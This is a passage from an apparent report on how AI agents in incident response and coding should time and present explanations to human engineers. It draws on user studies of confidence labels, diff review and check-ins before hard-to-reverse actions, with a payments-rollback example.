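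Confidence labels carry the same risk. ARGUS calculates its label from the share of queries that succeeded and the number of other sources it found. Two of the six engineers found the label useful, but three ignored it under stress or considered it harmful. One feared that showing high confidence too early would send the team in the wrong direction. The label measures how much evidence the assistant gathered, but the engineers who dismissed it wanted to know whether the diagnosis was right. Several proposed that gaps in the evidence could lower the label, but nothing could raise it above what the evidence supports.

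Giving people something concrete to inspect may also help. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. The four included destructive commands and changes to production settings. The survey doesn't show that diffs make anyone more careful, because people who are already careful may both inspect diffs and review actions closely.

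For the payments rollback, the log could show the engineer the error readings and recent changes, then ask for the most likely cause before revealing the agent's diagnosis. The engineer would then have an independent opinion to compare with "probable bug in version 41". If the log drew its list of changes from every system, it would include the new connection limit. Asking this after every routine retry would soon annoy people, so an operator should save the question for high-impact or uncertain actions.

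### When to explain

Only an explanation given before the action lets a person prevent harm. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. *Hedwig* (2026), a design for adjusting how much freedom a coding agent has, reports a survey of 21 experienced users, of whom 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

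These are preferences, and the high rate of approval without close review suggests that people don't always use the check-ins they ask for. Asking first also delays recovery. If an engineer takes five minutes to answer at 02:19, another 60 payments fail. Asking first therefore makes most sense when the action is hard to reverse, since a mistake could do far more harm than the delay.

An explanation immediately after the action suits a reversible repair, because the engineer can still easily undo the repair. Prompt review is also easier, and one participant in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues said it was hard to go back to a trace after missing the moment. But the engineer may still be busy with the incident. Four of the six ARGUS engineers found its reports too dense to use under pressure, and engineers asked for one or two sentences at the top that they could read in ten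 seconds. One engineer had been able to decide whether to escalate an off-hours alert from the report alone, without opening a laptop. This helps if the report is right, but a wrong summary could delay help until morning.

Explanations on request let readers test their own theories about an agent's behavior. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, a tool for searching video clips of an agent in situations the user specifies. Participants had to discover what triggered a change in a simulated car's driving. Five of those using ASQ-IT identified the right trigger at some point, and four of them confirmed it with the tool and submitted the correct answer. The study was too small for a statistical comparison with the alternative, in which software selected the clips.

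The weakness of this approach is that people have to suspect a problem before they ask. Many of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed would probably never have asked about a repair that passed its tests.

None of these studies compares the three timings for the same recovery action, so an operator has to use judgment to combine them. The payments agent could roll back without waiting, then immediately send the engineer a two-sentence summary that marks the cause as unconfirmed. Before deleting data to free up space, however, the agent should explain why and wait for an answer.
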